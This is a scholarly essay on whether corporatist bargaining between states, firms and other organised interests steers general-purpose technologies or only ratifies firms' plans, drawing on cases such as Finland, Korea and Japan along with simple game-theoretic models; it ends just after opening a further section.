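# Can Consensus-Based Government Steer a General-Purpose Technology?

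## Corporatist bargaining, general-purpose technologies and a test for steering

In corporatist bargaining, the state negotiates policy with a few recognised representatives of organised interests, who then help carry it out. In technology policy, those representatives come mainly from industry and academia. Governments in Europe and Japan have used such talks to plan computer research and telephone networks, and the European Union has recently tried something similar with rules for artificial intelligence. It is debatable whether these talks change the course of a technology on which most of the economy depends, or only give public approval, and often public money, to plans that firms had already made.

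An outside observer has trouble telling whether a government led firms or followed them, because an agreed plan that comes true looks the same in both cases. Suppose a ministry and an industry association agree that firms should move into mobile telephony, and five years later the firms have moved. The ministry may have led them there, or the firms may have told the ministry where they were going. Finland in the 1990s presents the same problem. High-technology goods rose from 7% of Finnish exports in 1990 to 23% by 2000, and spending on research and development climbed from 1% of GDP in the early 1980s to 3.5% by 2002. Ornston and Rehn, in *An Old Consensus in the “New” Economy?*, credit part of the change to bargains over technology policy among the state, employers and unions. They also lay out a rival account, equally consistent with the export figures, in which financial deregulation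 gave Finnish firms access to foreign capital and entry into the European Union in 1995 gave them customers. Nokia alone accounted for about a third of the country's research spending.

The difficulty is old. *Corporatism* (Winkler, 1976) traced the contradictory meanings that writers had given the word to a single source, which is that observers disagree about "who is controlling whom" when an active state deals with organised private interests.

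### Who bargains, and what they owe afterwards

The standard definition of corporatism comes from the political scientist Philippe Schmitter's *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974). Under corporatism, interests organise into a small number of bodies, one for each function in the economy. Membership is compulsory, and the bodies are hierarchical and do not compete with one another. The state recognises or licenses them, and sometimes creates them, and grants each a "representational monopoly" in its field. In exchange, the bodies accept some state control over how they choose leaders and what they demand. Schmitter meant this as an ideal type that no country need match in full, though he thought Brazil and Portugal came close at the time. The opposite of corporatism is pluralism, in which any number of voluntary groups compete for influence and the state licenses none of them.

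Brazil and Portugal were then dictatorships, and the word "corporatism" is still associated with dictatorship. Schmitter therefore separated state corporatism, in which a government creates the associations, from societal corporatism, in which they form independently and later win official recognition. Only the societal kind concerns democracies. Even there, the associations can gain considerable public power. Schmitter quotes a description of Sweden's as "agents of authority" that "deputize for the state in whole sectors of public life".

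For technology policy, what the groups do after the talks end matters more than how they organise. Streeck and Kenworthy (2005), in *Theories and practices of neocorporatism*, use this to distinguish pluralism from corporatism. Pluralist groups have, at most, a right to be heard before the government decides. Corporatist groups help make the decision, help carry it out, and take responsibility for their members' compliance. A lobbyist who wins a tax break owes the state nothing further. Open consultation doesn't bind its participants either, since anyone may comment, the ministry decides, and commenters promise nothing.

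State command lies on the other side. Winkler distinguished three roles a state can play towards private business. In the facilitative role it maintains property law, a currency and fair competition. In the supportive role it also offers subsidies, training and technological development, but the owner keeps the initiative. In the directive role it tells firms what they must and must not do. Winkler used the word corporatism only for the directive role. His example was Britain's Planning Agreements of the mid-1970s, which in their original form would have covered investment, product development and the choice of technology at major companies. The law Parliament passed in 1975 kept only a much weaker version.

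Few others follow Winkler this far. *Corporatism and State Theory* (Gerber, 1995), a review of two decades of literature, found that most accounts of democratic corporatism rest on mutual dependence. Groups turn to the state for things they cannot achieve alone, and the state turns to groups for information, expertise and help in carrying out policy. Gerber cites David Coates, who even saw the growth of corporatist structures as a symptom of a weak state. Mutual dependence seems to describe technology programmes better, since a ministry seldom knows as much about chips as the people who make them. But it doesn't settle who influences whom, because a state that depends on firms for information may also depend on them for its goals.

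Corporatist bargaining often appears in countries that govern by consensus, and the two are easily confused. In *Patterns of Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) distinguishes majoritarian democracy, in which the government follows the wishes of the majority when people disagree, from consensus democracy, in which it follows the wishes of "as many people as possible" and treats a bare majority as only a minimum. He derives ten institutional contrasts from this distinction, including coalition versus single-party cabinets and proportional versus winner-take-all elections. Corporatist interest groups are also on his list, so he treats them as part of consensus democracy. In *Patterns of democracy reconsidered*, Giuliani reran some of Lijphart's analyses with corporatism and consensus democracy separated, and calls the relationship between them ambiguous.

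A government with a solid majority can bargain with its computer makers, and a broad coalition can legislate without their agreement. Consensus-based government therefore has a narrower meaning here: government that acts only after the main affected parties have agreed. This gives each party something close to a veto and, critics say, slows decisions. Lijphart weighs the speed and coherence of majority rule against the advantages of more deliberate decisions, finds the case for the latter "at least slightly stronger", and calls the empirical evidence mixed. He was judging government in general, and the balance could well differ for a technology that changes while the parties are still negotiating.

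### From wages to research budgets

Corporatist bargaining began with pay. According to Streeck and Kenworthy, many European governments after 1945 wanted unions to hold back wage claims but could not order them to, because the law or political prudence protected free collective bargaining. Governments instead gave unions legal privileges, welfare measures and a role in making economic policy alongside employers, in return for wage restraint. In Finland, central wage bargaining became permanent in 1967, after an election brought in a social democratic coalition and the unions formed a broader confederation.

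When that bargain came under strain, some countries kept negotiating but turned to other issues. Ornston and Rehn describe how Finns in the 1990s used three-sided talks for new purposes in new forums, most visibly in technology policy. In *Creative Corporatism*, Ornston argues more broadly that Nordic countries with little high-technology industry redirected cooperation among organised economic interests towards research, skills and venture capital, and moved into software, biotechnology and telecommunications.

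When the subject of bargaining changed from wages to research, the participants tended to change too. Unions can promise industrial peace in a wage round, but that is of little use in planning a research programme, which requires the kind of knowledge universities have. The innovation literature calls the new grouping of university, industry and government the "Triple Helix", and *Theorizing the Triple Helix model* (Cai and Etzkowitz, 2020) stresses the university's enhanced role in it. Labour kept a central role in some places, however. *How Old Ideas Shape New Investments* (Ornston, 2012) finds that Denmark moved to a knowledge economy through cooperation between industry and labour, which produced investment in training, while Finland did so through cooperation between state and industry, which produced investment in research.

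Japan is hard to classify. In 1979 two political scientists called its system "corporatism without labor". Streeck and Kenworthy doubt that the label fits, because Japanese unions had lost their national political force by the 1950s. They also do not count cooperation between workers and managers inside one company as corporatism, because no association stands above the competing firms. Gerber, following Alan Cawson, uses a broader definition that includes bargaining at three levels: nationally between peak associations, within a sector, and with individual firms. Technology programmes mostly involve the sector and firm levels.

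Bargaining over technology commits fewer people than bargaining over wages. A union federation that agrees to wage restraint speaks for thousands of workplaces and has some means of holding them to the agreement, whereas a computer maker commits only itself and a professor on an advisory board commits hardly anybody. The state also has worse information about technology than about wages. A union's wage claim is usually public before the talks start, so everyone can see how much the union conceded, but a firm's research plans are private and the state learns of them from the firm itself.

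### What there is to steer

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg define a general-purpose technology as one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau 2005) uses these three features to compare electricity with computing in the United States. Electricity did better on breadth of use. It reached 1% of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry around 1894 and levelled off by about 1929, with every sector adopting at roughly the same time. Computing spread less evenly. By 1975 the six heaviest users among 62 sectors had put more than 5% of their capital into computer equipment and software, while some other sectors made no substantial use of it until after 1985. Computing was well ahead on improvement and further invention, with prices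 falling at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had. The paper adds that most technologies have all three features to some degree, so the category has no sharp boundary.

Each feature makes bargaining harder. The technology spreads so widely that a small group of negotiators cannot include everyone it will affect. It improves steadily, so a five-year plan may be out of date by its second year. Much of its eventual value lies in other people's inventions, which nobody can write into an agreement beforehand. Results also come late. American productivity growth fell when electricity arrived in the 1890s and recovered only after 1915, once machines with their own motors and central power grids had become common. An evaluation of electricity policy in 1905 would have been too pessimistic.

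"Steering" such a technology can mean four things. A state might try to change its pace (how fast the most advanced work moves), its technical direction (which designs engineers pursue), or its spread (which firms and households adopt it, and how soon). It might also set conditions of use, such as safety tests, limits on purpose, or duties to customers.

Success at one item on this list is weak evidence of success at the others. Around 1900, many textile mills replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but still drove their looms from the same overhead shafts. A subsidy for connecting mills to the grid would have spread electricity without changing the design of the factory. Some of the disagreement over whether corporatist bargaining ratifies a technology, steers it, or spreads it without leading it comes from people having different items in mind.

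### Three records to compare

Steering happens when a bargain moves firms in the direction the state sought, compared with what they would otherwise have done. Ratification happens when a bargain approves or funds plans firms would have carried out anyway. Telling them apart requires records of what the firms planned before the bargain, what the parties agreed, and what the firms then did.

Take a firm that plans to spend 80 on design A and 20 on design B. The state prefers B and, after talks, pays 10 towards it. A year later someone adds up everything spent on each design, including the state's 10. Three possible results:

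| Total on A | Total on B | Firm's own money on A | Firm's own money on B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 10 | Substitution |
| 80 | 30 | 80 | 20 | Extra work |
| 60 | 50 | 60 | 40 | Redirection |

With totals of 80 for A and 20 for B, the public money replaced 10 of the firm's own, which the firm could spend elsewhere or pay out to shareholders, and B got no additional funding. With 80 and 30, the firm did everything it had planned and the state's 10 was added to B. That is modest steering, since more work on B took place, but the state paid for all of the increase and the firm's own priorities did not change. With 60 and 50, the firm also moved 20 of its own money from A to B.

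A programme's additionality is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it, and estimates of it depend heavily on what is measured. Total spending on the two designs rose by 0, 10 and 10 in the three cases, so a study of total research spending alone cannot distinguish extra work from redirection. Spending on B rose by 0, 10 and 30. The firm's own spending on B changed by −10, 0 and +20, and only this measure shows whether its priorities moved.

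The agreed plan is also needed, because the other two records can mislead without it. If the parties agreed on 60 and 50 and the result was 80 and 30, the firm took the money without making the shift it had promised. If they agreed on 80 and 30 and the result was 60 and 50, the additional shift probably has some other cause, such as a failure of design A in the laboratory, and should not be credited to the bargain. If they agreed on 80 and 20 and that was the result, the state paid 10 to ratify the firm's plan.

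The first record is the weak point, because a firm that expects a subsidy for B has reason to understate what it planned to spend on B. If it says 20 when it meant 30, a result of 80 and 30 looks like extra work but is really substitution. Budgets and board papers from before the talks are therefore more reliable than a grant application. Even an honest plan is only a forecast, and firms change course when a rival succeeds or a price collapses. The usual remedy is to compare the subsidised firms with similar firms outside the bargain, as economists have done for research consortia, in which firms do agreed research together. Spending also has to be tracked for more than one year. If the firm spends 30 on B this year and only 10 the next, the subsidy has brought work forward without adding any, though doing it sooner may be useful.

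Money is the easiest to count, but the same comparison works for pace, spread and conditions of use. Pace can be measured by dates, spread by the share of firms or households that have adopted the technology, and conditions of use by what companies do. If a company already runs safety tests before each release, a code that requires those tests formalizes what it already does. If the company adds a test it had earlier decided against, or holds back a product it had scheduled, the code has arguably steered it.

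## The case that bargaining only ratifies industry's plans

Several political scientists have given reasons to expect that such records will mostly show government ratifying industry's plans. Firms own the laboratories and factories and employ the engineers, so a ministry can announce a technology plan but needs firms to carry it out. It therefore tends to ask for what firms are already willing to do. The resulting agreement may be sincere on both sides but change very little.

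Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist who had helped to found the theory of pluralism, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets it out at length. Voters punish governments for unemployment, inflation and slow growth, but in a market economy companies make most of the decisions that lead to these problems. A government cannot order a company to invest and can only offer inducements, such as subsidies, tax breaks, infrastructure and protection from imports. An official who understands this will defer to business on many questions and, in Lindblom's words, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so." Lindblom called this the privileged position of business and thought no other interest group, including trade unions, had anything like it.

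Much of the state's deference to business happens before negotiations begin. Lindblom held that government and business adjust to each other partly through direct negotiation but, more importantly, by anticipating each other's interests. A ministry may drop an idea it knows firms will dislike without ever proposing it. This complicates the comparison of plans, agreements and results, because the state's opening proposal may already reflect what firms want. If firms then accept the whole proposal, the state appears to have steered them. To find out whether it did, a researcher would need the drafts that officials discarded as well as the firms' budgets.

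In *The Business of the Japanese State*, Richard Samuels (1987) reached a related conclusion about Japan, whose state looked strong. Japan depends unusually heavily on imported fuel, and state energy companies are common in the industrial democracies, yet the Japanese government did not become an energy producer. To find out why, Samuels traced the history of coal, oil, electricity and alternative energy through archives and more than a hundred interviews. His explanation is "reciprocal consent", a continually renegotiated bargain in which the state gets jurisdiction over a market and private industry keeps control of it. By his account, the state initiated more than 90% of the changes to these markets, but proposals for state control repeatedly ended as less direct measures. Counting only who proposed each policy would therefore overstate the state's power over Japanese energy.

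Electricity is a general-purpose technology, so this evidence is relevant to computing and AI. But Samuels mainly asked who owned and ran the industry. A state that failed to gain ownership or control could still influence which technologies the owners chose.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper examines the rules on buying and selling companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He concludes in the last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that business power falls as political salience rises, where salience is how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues. When salience is low, organised managers largely write the rules, more because of their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators than because of campaign donations.

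Few voters follow how a ministry divides money between chip designs, so research programmes should be quiet in this sense. This is an inference, because Culpepper's evidence concerns company law. His finding also implies that firms lose influence when the public starts to care. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper points to Switzerland, where a united business community lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay.

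None of these three writers went as far as saying that bargaining only ratifies industry's plans. Lindblom accepted that businesses do not always get their way, though "they get a great deal". A more defensible claim is that bargaining normally ratifies those plans on issues the public ignores, and that any steering needs a special explanation.

### Knowledge, drafting, refusal and exit

The position rests on four advantages that firms bring to the talks. The most obvious is technical knowledge that ministries lack. Culpepper observes that governments often pass issues to expert committees, and that these committees are biased towards business because many of their members are managers or people whom firms appointed. University researchers could offer a second opinion, but many of those closest to a commercial technology also work with the firms that make it.

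A state can pay for its own expertise, as the American armed services did. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, describes how they kept large staffs of engineers and cost analysts to check what defence contractors told them, amounting to a "parallel hierarchy" beside the firms' own management. McNaugher concluded that to make decisions for business in this way, the government would have to duplicate much of what business does.

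Firms also tend to draft the proposals that governments choose among. A committee ranking five projects can choose among those five, but it cannot choose a sixth that nobody submitted. In the 1980s large electronics companies helped to draft ESPRIT, the European Community's computing research programme, before governments approved it. Lindblom worried more broadly that subjects unwelcome to business, such as corporate autonomy, never reach the public agenda. Heinrich, in *Beyond formal politics*, uses "epistemic business power" to describe firms' related ability to use strategic communication to influence which issues, goals and instruments policymakers consider at all. This influence is difficult to measure, because officials who come to share a company's view of what is technically sensible may have been persuaded by good evidence, and the documents will look much the same whether they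 were or not.

Even a plan the state drafts alone needs firms to act on it, and they can refuse. Lindblom regarded the business veto as the most important of the many vetoes in modern democracies. McNaugher recounts that in the early years of nuclear power, the US Atomic Energy Commission offered key firms assured profits to build experimental plants, but only a few accepted, without much enthusiasm. Firms can also decline a voluntary agreement, as Meta did in 2025 with the European Union's Code of Practice for AI models.

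Refusal works best when firms refuse together, and they don't always manage it. After the financial crisis, the British government made clear that it would impose structural reforms on large banks. Culpepper, drawing on work by Scott James, reports that the banks then stopped defending their common interest and each began to worry about how the rules would affect it. A government that can divide an industry like this has more room to act than the ratification view suggests.

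The last advantage is that a firm can take its investment elsewhere, or let officials worry that it might. Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people that had lost many residents since reunification. Other German states wanted the plant too, and in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern politicians blamed one another for losing it. Brandenburg's leaders had to change zoning plans, clear a 300-hectare forest and move a railway station by two kilometres. But Tesla still had to follow German planning law, which applied in every state. The company had planned to start production in July 2021, but environmental tests and residents' appeals held up the final permit, and the plant opened only in March 2022.

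Capital mobility is a serious problem for corporatist theory, since a bargain lasts only while both sides need it. *Corporatism and the 'privileged position' of business* examines the conflict between Lindblom and theorists such as Schmitter, and treats capital mobility as important to the stability of corporatist systems. Its cases are Sweden and Norway, both usually regarded as strongholds of corporatism.

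Companies can also depend on governments, though. Culpepper describes research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on Ireland, which built its growth on American computing companies. Every Irish government had to consider what those companies wanted, but the companies came to rely on Irish tax policy and on Ireland's defence of their interests in the European Union. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government courted German car makers while imposing punishing taxes on foreign banks. Threats to leave seem to influence a government mainly when they come from firms central to its economic strategy. Makers of a general-purpose technology may well be among those firms, but a company that sells a lot in a country also loses something by leaving.

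### Why associations find it hard to pick winners

A separate argument concerns the associations that do the bargaining. In *Are Industrial Policy and Corporatism Compatible?*, Kenworthy (1990) argued that an interest group's representatives keep their legitimacy by winning benefits for all their members, while industrial policy has to be selective and will leave some members with nothing. He was answering commentators who saw corporatism as an ideal way to carry out industrial policy because it is good at producing consensus.

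Suppose an association has ten chip makers as members and the state has 100 to spend. The ministry would like to give 50 each to two firms, because a serious attempt at a new design costs at least 40. If the association's president agrees, the eight members that get nothing will question why they pay dues. The president therefore has a strong reason to ask for 10 each, which satisfies all ten firms but funds no new designs. Wage restraint caused less of this problem, because a pay norm could apply to every member alike.

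Kenworthy tests the argument on postwar Japan, Sweden and West Germany, and judges that their experience supports his skepticism. The countries are a sensible choice because Sweden had some of the strongest associations anywhere and Japan was famous for selective industrial policy, although Japan fits the corporatist label poorly, as Kenworthy later wrote with Streeck. If selection and corporatism went together easily, we would expect at least one of the three to show it. Three countries are still a small sample, and the Finnish bargains over technology policy came after Kenworthy wrote. The argument also sheds little light on talks with a single firm, where the state selects by deciding whom to invite. That solves the association's problem but leaves the ministry dependent on the company it picked.

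Doubting that associations can select is different from doubting that states should steer at all. Kenworthy now argues, in *The Good Society* (2026), that the evidence does not support state guidance as a general way for rich democracies to grow faster. Countries with a strong tradition of it, including France and Japan, grew no faster than others between 1979 and 2019 once he adjusted for how rich they were at the start. But he sees a strong case for steering towards other goals, including national security and clean energy.

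### What it takes to move a firm

A small model shows how the firms' advantages combine. The numbers are invented for illustration. A firm has a plan, and the state asks it to depart from that plan by some distance *d*. Doing so costs the firm *c·d²*, where *c* is larger for firms that find change harder. The cost rises with the square of *d* because small adjustments are cheap, while large ones mean scrapping equipment and retraining people. In return the firm receives a subsidy and avoids a penalty that it might suffer if it refused, such as a law harsher than the deal. It agrees only when:

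*c·d²* ≤ subsidy + (probability of the penalty × size of the penalty)

Let *c* be 1, the subsidy 4, and the penalty 10 with a probability of one half. The right-hand side is then 4 + 5 = 9, so the firm will accept any *d* up to 3. Without the subsidy and the penalty, the largest *d* it will accept is 0, which means it will sign only its own plan.

| Situation (*c* = 1) | Subsidy plus expected cost of refusing | Largest *d* the firm accepts |
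|---|---|---|
| Subsidy and penalty | 9 | 3 |
| Penalty only | 5 | about 2.2 |
| Subsidy only | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Subsidy and penalty, but the firm can leave the country at a cost of 2 | 5 | about 2.2 |

In the last row, the firm refuses, waits to see whether it is penalized, and leaves only if it is. Its average loss from refusing then falls from 5 to 1, which removes most of the threat.

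In the same example, the firm's other advantages reduce what the state can get. If the firm persuades the ministry that *c* is 4 when it is really 1, the ministry will think it can ask for at most 1.5, half of what the firm would have accepted. If the firm writes the draft and includes no option beyond *d* = 1, the state gets at most 1.

Steering by subsidy also becomes expensive in the model. Moving the firm by 6 takes inducements worth 36, four times as much as moving it by 3. Lindblom had suggested that governments could buy out the business veto with assured profits, as he thought the Pentagon did. McNaugher objected that many defence contractors accept Pentagon control because they have no other customers, whereas ordinary firms can sell elsewhere. He added that managers value their autonomy for its own sake, as Lindblom had also argued. If the firm in the model wanted 5 just to let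 officials into its decisions, the largest move it would accept would fall from 3 to 2.

In this model, only money and threats change what the firm does, and a state could use either without holding talks. A proponent of the ratification view would add that technology subsidies are usually small compared with the firms' own budgets, and that governments seldom threaten an industry they are trying to promote.

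The argument depends on the assumption that firms settle their plans before they meet the state and that the meeting cannot change them, so the model measures *d* from a fixed point. Lindblom's own work gives a reason to doubt this. He stressed that the market leaves companies a great deal of discretion, including over which technology to use, and that they often have no clear market data to guide these choices. He even argued that democratic control over such decisions need not raise costs. In the model's terms, *c* may be close to zero for some of the choices that matter most. Heinrich's argument raises a similar difficulty. If firms can change what officials believe about a technology, it's hard to see why officials, professors or rival firms could never change what a company believes. A chip maker undecided between two designs gives up nothing by choosing either, so a conversation might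 be enough to settle which one it builds.

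## The case that bargaining can steer

Scholars who think bargaining can steer an industry accept that companies own the laboratories and know more about technology than ministries do. But companies are often unsure where a technology is heading and what their suppliers, customers and rivals will do about it, and officials who talk to all these firms can change what each expects. These scholars therefore care less about how much a state intervenes than about what kind of officials it has and how those officials deal with firms.

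### Close to firms without belonging to them

In *Embedded Autonomy*, the sociologist Peter Evans (1995) compared the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea in the 1970s and 1980s. He drew heavily on interviews with dozens of current and former officials. According to conventional analysis at the end of the 1960s, none of the three countries had a chance in computing. In each, a few people who believed in local production gained influential government posts, and the state then sheltered local firms from foreign competition while they learned the business. By the late 1980s Brazil had a computer industry worth billions of dollars, India had prospects in software exports, and Korean conglomerates were competing with the world's leading makers of memory chips.

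Korea's industry was the largest and most robust, which Evans attributes to "embedded autonomy". Officials are autonomous because they are hired on merit and offered long careers, which commits them to the ministry's goals. They are embedded because they deal regularly with firms and keep renegotiating those goals with them. Evans argues that a state needs both. Officials without close ties to firms lack information and have nobody to carry out their plans, but those with such ties also need a strong organisation behind them to rise above the interests of the firms they know.

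Brazil and India also used much of their administrative capacity on restrictive rules and state-owned computer makers. Korea had already helped private firms into related industries, so its officials could concentrate on pushing and helping them as the technology changed. Korean firms started with more industrial experience, which complicates Evans's explanation a little, because three countries are too few to separate that advantage from the quality of the officials. Still, protection from foreign competition changed what local firms could profitably do, so it is hard to describe that protection as approval of plans they already had.

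Evans did not expect the state's influence to last, because its success in building up local firms would reduce its leverage over them. As the firms grew, foreign companies became willing to work with them, and IBM, for example, formed a joint venture in India. The local firms gave up the profits that came from state protection in return for their partners' technology and market power, and then needed officials less. Evans thought they could still have used official help, since the new alliances tended to turn local firms effectively into subsidiaries.

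The political scientist Linda Weiss calls her version of the argument "governed interdependence". Government and industry remain independent and negotiate, but the state sets the broader goals and monitors progress towards them. This resembles Samuels's reciprocal consent, except that Weiss thinks the state can use the negotiation to hold firms to a public purpose. She also disputes the claim that open markets and international agreements have taken this ability away from governments, pointing to social policy, industrial and technology policy, and financial reform as areas where domestic institutions still matter. If she is right, companies gain less leverage from threatening to leave the country than the ratification view assumes.

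In *Small States in World Markets* (1985), the political scientist Peter Katzenstein studied seven small European states that could neither protect their industries for long nor dictate terms abroad. They opened their markets and compensated the people who lost out, through constant bargaining among centralised interest groups that thought of themselves as partners. Workers who expect compensation have less reason to block a new machine. But Ornston and Rehn point out that in Katzenstein's account, Austria gradually upgraded its existing industries rather than moving into new ones.

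Iceland shows that the results of bargaining depend heavily on who takes part. *The corporatist model and its value* (2013) traces the country's financial crash partly to a form of corporatism organised around business sectors, which gave free-market reformers an ideal framework for their programme. Iceland lacked both the broader bargaining that Katzenstein described and a prevailing culture of consensus. One country's banking crisis is weak evidence about technology, but it is relevant because technology programmes also tend to include only industry and its closest academic partners.

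### Finland, Denmark and Ireland

Ornston makes a bolder claim than Katzenstein. In *Creative Corporatism*, he treats Finland as the critical case because success in high technology seemed least likely there. If old corporatist networks could speed up Finland's move into new industries, they did more than slow change.

In 1979 Finland set up a Technology Committee of business leaders, university administrators, union representatives and policymakers. Its successor, the Science and Technology Policy Council, included the prime minister. According to Ornston and Rehn, the committee resolved to raise national research spending to 2% of GDP by the early 1990s and prompted the creation of Tekes, an agency that came to distribute about a third of public research money. Employers' associations that could no longer legally fix prices began to organise joint research instead. Public support eventually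 reached almost every large high-technology firm and at least a third of small and medium-sized ones.

Unions had reason to fear this policy, since new technology can destroy jobs, but they supported it. In exchange they got seats on Tekes and the council, and an effective veto over controversial labour-market reforms. Their wage restraint also left firms with higher profits, which paid for much of the growth in private research. The bargain plausibly changed the unions' behaviour, since they might well have resisted the policy without it. The downside was high unemployment, which was still about 9% in the early 2000s.

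The evidence on the firms themselves is less clear. The government aimed for research spending of 2.7% of GDP by 2000. Spending went well past that, but without Nokia it would have been only about 2.3% in 2002. Company spending rose faster than the state's, so public money did not simply replace private money. Ornston and Rehn also cite several surveys and econometric studies that link the policy to more private research. However, a target for total spending does not specify which technologies firms should pursue, and Nokia had its own reasons to invest in mobile phones.

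Denmark and Ireland used the same kind of bargaining for other purposes. Danish governments worked with employers and unions to modernise food, clothing and furniture firms, many of them small, by linking training to their needs. Denmark lagged in high-technology output. Ireland's government turned to unions and employers in 1987, when it seemed more likely to copy Britain's deregulation, and exchanged tax concessions for wage restraint and public austerity. It aimed to attract multinational companies, which brought their technology with them. Of the three countries, only Finland used bargaining to push domestic firms towards radically new products.

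Ornston later stressed the dangers of Finland's approach. *When the High Road Becomes the Low Road* (2014) used the country to set out the limits of specialising in high technology. A subsequent book, reviewed in EuropeNow, extended the argument to the Nordic countries generally. Nordic leaders often know one another from school, military service or family, and these ties help them agree on reforms quickly. The same ties can lead a country to commit too much to one idea, which Ornston calls "overshooting".

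*The Unbearable Riskiness of Concentration*, published on nordics.info, reports that Nokia's handsets and related equipment made up 20% of Finnish exports at the company's peak. After Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, Nokia's handset business collapsed. Finland's current account went from a surplus of nearly 7% of GDP to a deficit, and more than a decade of stagnation began. The article blames this on dependence on Nokia as much as on austerity during the euro crisis.

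Overshooting does not prove that the bargains had an effect, because foreign investors were also investing heavily in Finnish telecommunications. A state that only added its support to a boom already under way would have ended up with much the same exposure to Nokia.

### Why firms wait for one another

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who defined general-purpose technologies, also explained why markets may develop them too slowly. A company designing a new kind of processor will sell more of them if software firms write programs that exploit the design, and software firms will write those programs if they expect the processor to sell. Each side pays the full cost of its own work but gets only part of the benefit, so each does less than would suit both, or waits for the other to go first. The chip company's plan, if a ministry asked for it, would therefore depend on what the software firms do.

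Firms here have not fixed their plans before the talks, contrary to what the ratification view assumes, and cannot sensibly do so alone. In *Dominance and Change in the Global Computer Industry*, Ó Riain (2006) similarly argues that states can offer a vision that moves an economy out of "damaging equilibria sustained by uncertainty and fragmentation", in which everyone's caution justifies everyone else's.

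A simple game shows how this could work without any payment. Two firms each choose design A or design B, and their products are useful only if the designs match. Each cell lists firm 1's earnings first and firm 2's second.

| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Suppose both firms now use A. Each would rather both used B, but a firm that switches alone drops from 2 to 0, so both stay with A. Let *p* be firm 1's estimate of the probability that firm 2 will switch. Firm 1 expects to earn 3*p* from choosing B and 2(1 − *p*) from choosing A, so it prefers B when *p* is above 0.4. The state can therefore move both firms to B, without offering money or making threats, through talks that raise each firm's estimate from, say, 0.1 to 0.5.

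The firms also have reason to believe each other. A firm that meant to stay with A would lose by promising B, because it would then earn 0 instead of 2.

Now suppose that B is worth 4 to firm 1 and only 1 to firm 2. Firm 2 prefers A, and talk alone will not persuade it to switch. But together the firms earn 5 from B and 4 from A, so firm 1 could pay 1.5 to firm 2 to switch, leaving each with 2.5. Organised groups that deal with one another year after year are well placed to arrange such compensation. Spencer, Murtha and Lenway (2005), in *How Governments Matter to New Industry Creation*, argue that corporatist structures make collective action problems easier to overcome, because groups have settled roles and duties and consensual politics compensates losers.

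Spencer and colleagues mention the Danish wind-turbine industry, where manufacturers and turbine owners formed associations that influenced critical parts of the design, provided testing and helped manufacturers prepare for government certification. Manufacturers and owners thus worked out together what to build.

That example also raises a problem for the argument, because firms can form an association or agree on a standard by themselves. A ministry that merely attends the meeting has only ratified the outcome. The state can claim credit only if it supplies something the firms lack. It may be able to bring together rivals who distrust each other, reassure them that joint work will not break competition law, or promise to buy the first products, as public telephone operators could when European firms and governments agreed on the GSM mobile standard.

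Coordination can also make things worse. If everyone leaves the talks believing that B is worth 3 when it is really worth 1, both firms switch and their earnings fall from 2 to 1. Without the talks, they would have stayed with A. Finland's overshooting looks a little like this, since a small, well-connected elite can convince itself of a mistaken view as quickly as it can convince others.

### The shadow of hierarchy

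In the first version of the game, both firms want what the state wants. Governments also ask for things that cost firms money and earn them nothing, such as less pollution or more safety testing. Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, explained that negotiations can still produce these when the state can legislate or impose terms if the negotiators fail to agree. He called this threat the shadow of hierarchy. Like the penalty in the earlier bargaining model, it leaves firms worse off if they refuse.

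Officials may never need to state the threat, because a firm that expects a law will offer something to avoid it. Lindblom described officials who drop proposals they know business will dislike, and in Scharpf's argument companies adjust in the same way to what they expect from the state. The threat also helps firms cooperate. A paper mill that pays for recycling while its rivals do not will lose business. If the alternative is a law that binds every mill, each has a reason to join a common scheme and to complain about members who cheat.

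Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert tested this idea on self-regulation in the European plastics and paper industries. They found that the prospect of legislation was an important reason firms made voluntary commitments. Makers of the plastic PVC, for example, pledged in 2000 to phase out certain additives and recycle more waste while the European Commission was weighing legal limits. This is better evidence of steering than the Finnish research figures, because the firms had no obvious commercial reason to volunteer.

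The threat of legislation does not carry over easily to research, however. Parliament can require firms to recycle a given tonnage but cannot order them to invent a better chip, so the threat should work best on conditions of use and worst on technical direction. Consensus-based government also undermines the threat's credibility by promising never to act without agreement. Scharpf's argument favours a state that prefers agreement but can act without it.

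### What the state needs, and the problem of catching up

The case for steering therefore holds only under three conditions. The state needs officials who can tell a good technical proposal from a self-serving one. It also needs something that firms want, such as money, orders or access to a market, and Evans's computer makers show what happens when firms find it elsewhere. Officials must also be able to withdraw support from firms that do not deliver. Ó Riain describes how the governments of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore negotiated support in return for export performance, which was measurable and hard to fake. He warns that such arrangements are stable only for a time, because agencies tend to fall under firms' influence or lose touch with them.

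Critics object that most of these successes came from countries that were catching up. A Korean official in the 1980s could see from American and Japanese memory chips what a local firm should learn to make, and could judge the firm's progress against a product already on sale. Nobody working at the frontier of a technology has such a guide. Evans himself limited his study to newly industrialising countries, partly because they were more desperate for industrial change than rich ones.

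Defenders reply that states have also influenced technology at the frontier. By Ó Riain's figures, the American government accounted for 54% of the computer market in the early 1950s, 21% in 1959 and 10% in 1966. Military agencies paid for research and insisted on high quality, and American firms went on to dominate the world market. This answers the claim that states can only help firms copy. But the armed forces were a customer with their own engineers, which is quite different from corporatist bargaining.

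The coordination game suggests another reply. Firms at the frontier are less sure which design will win, so more of them are undecided and talks have more to settle. But officials and professors are less sure too, and if they choose the wrong design, a successful consensus will leave few firms working on the right one.

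## The case that consensus spreads a technology but does not lead it

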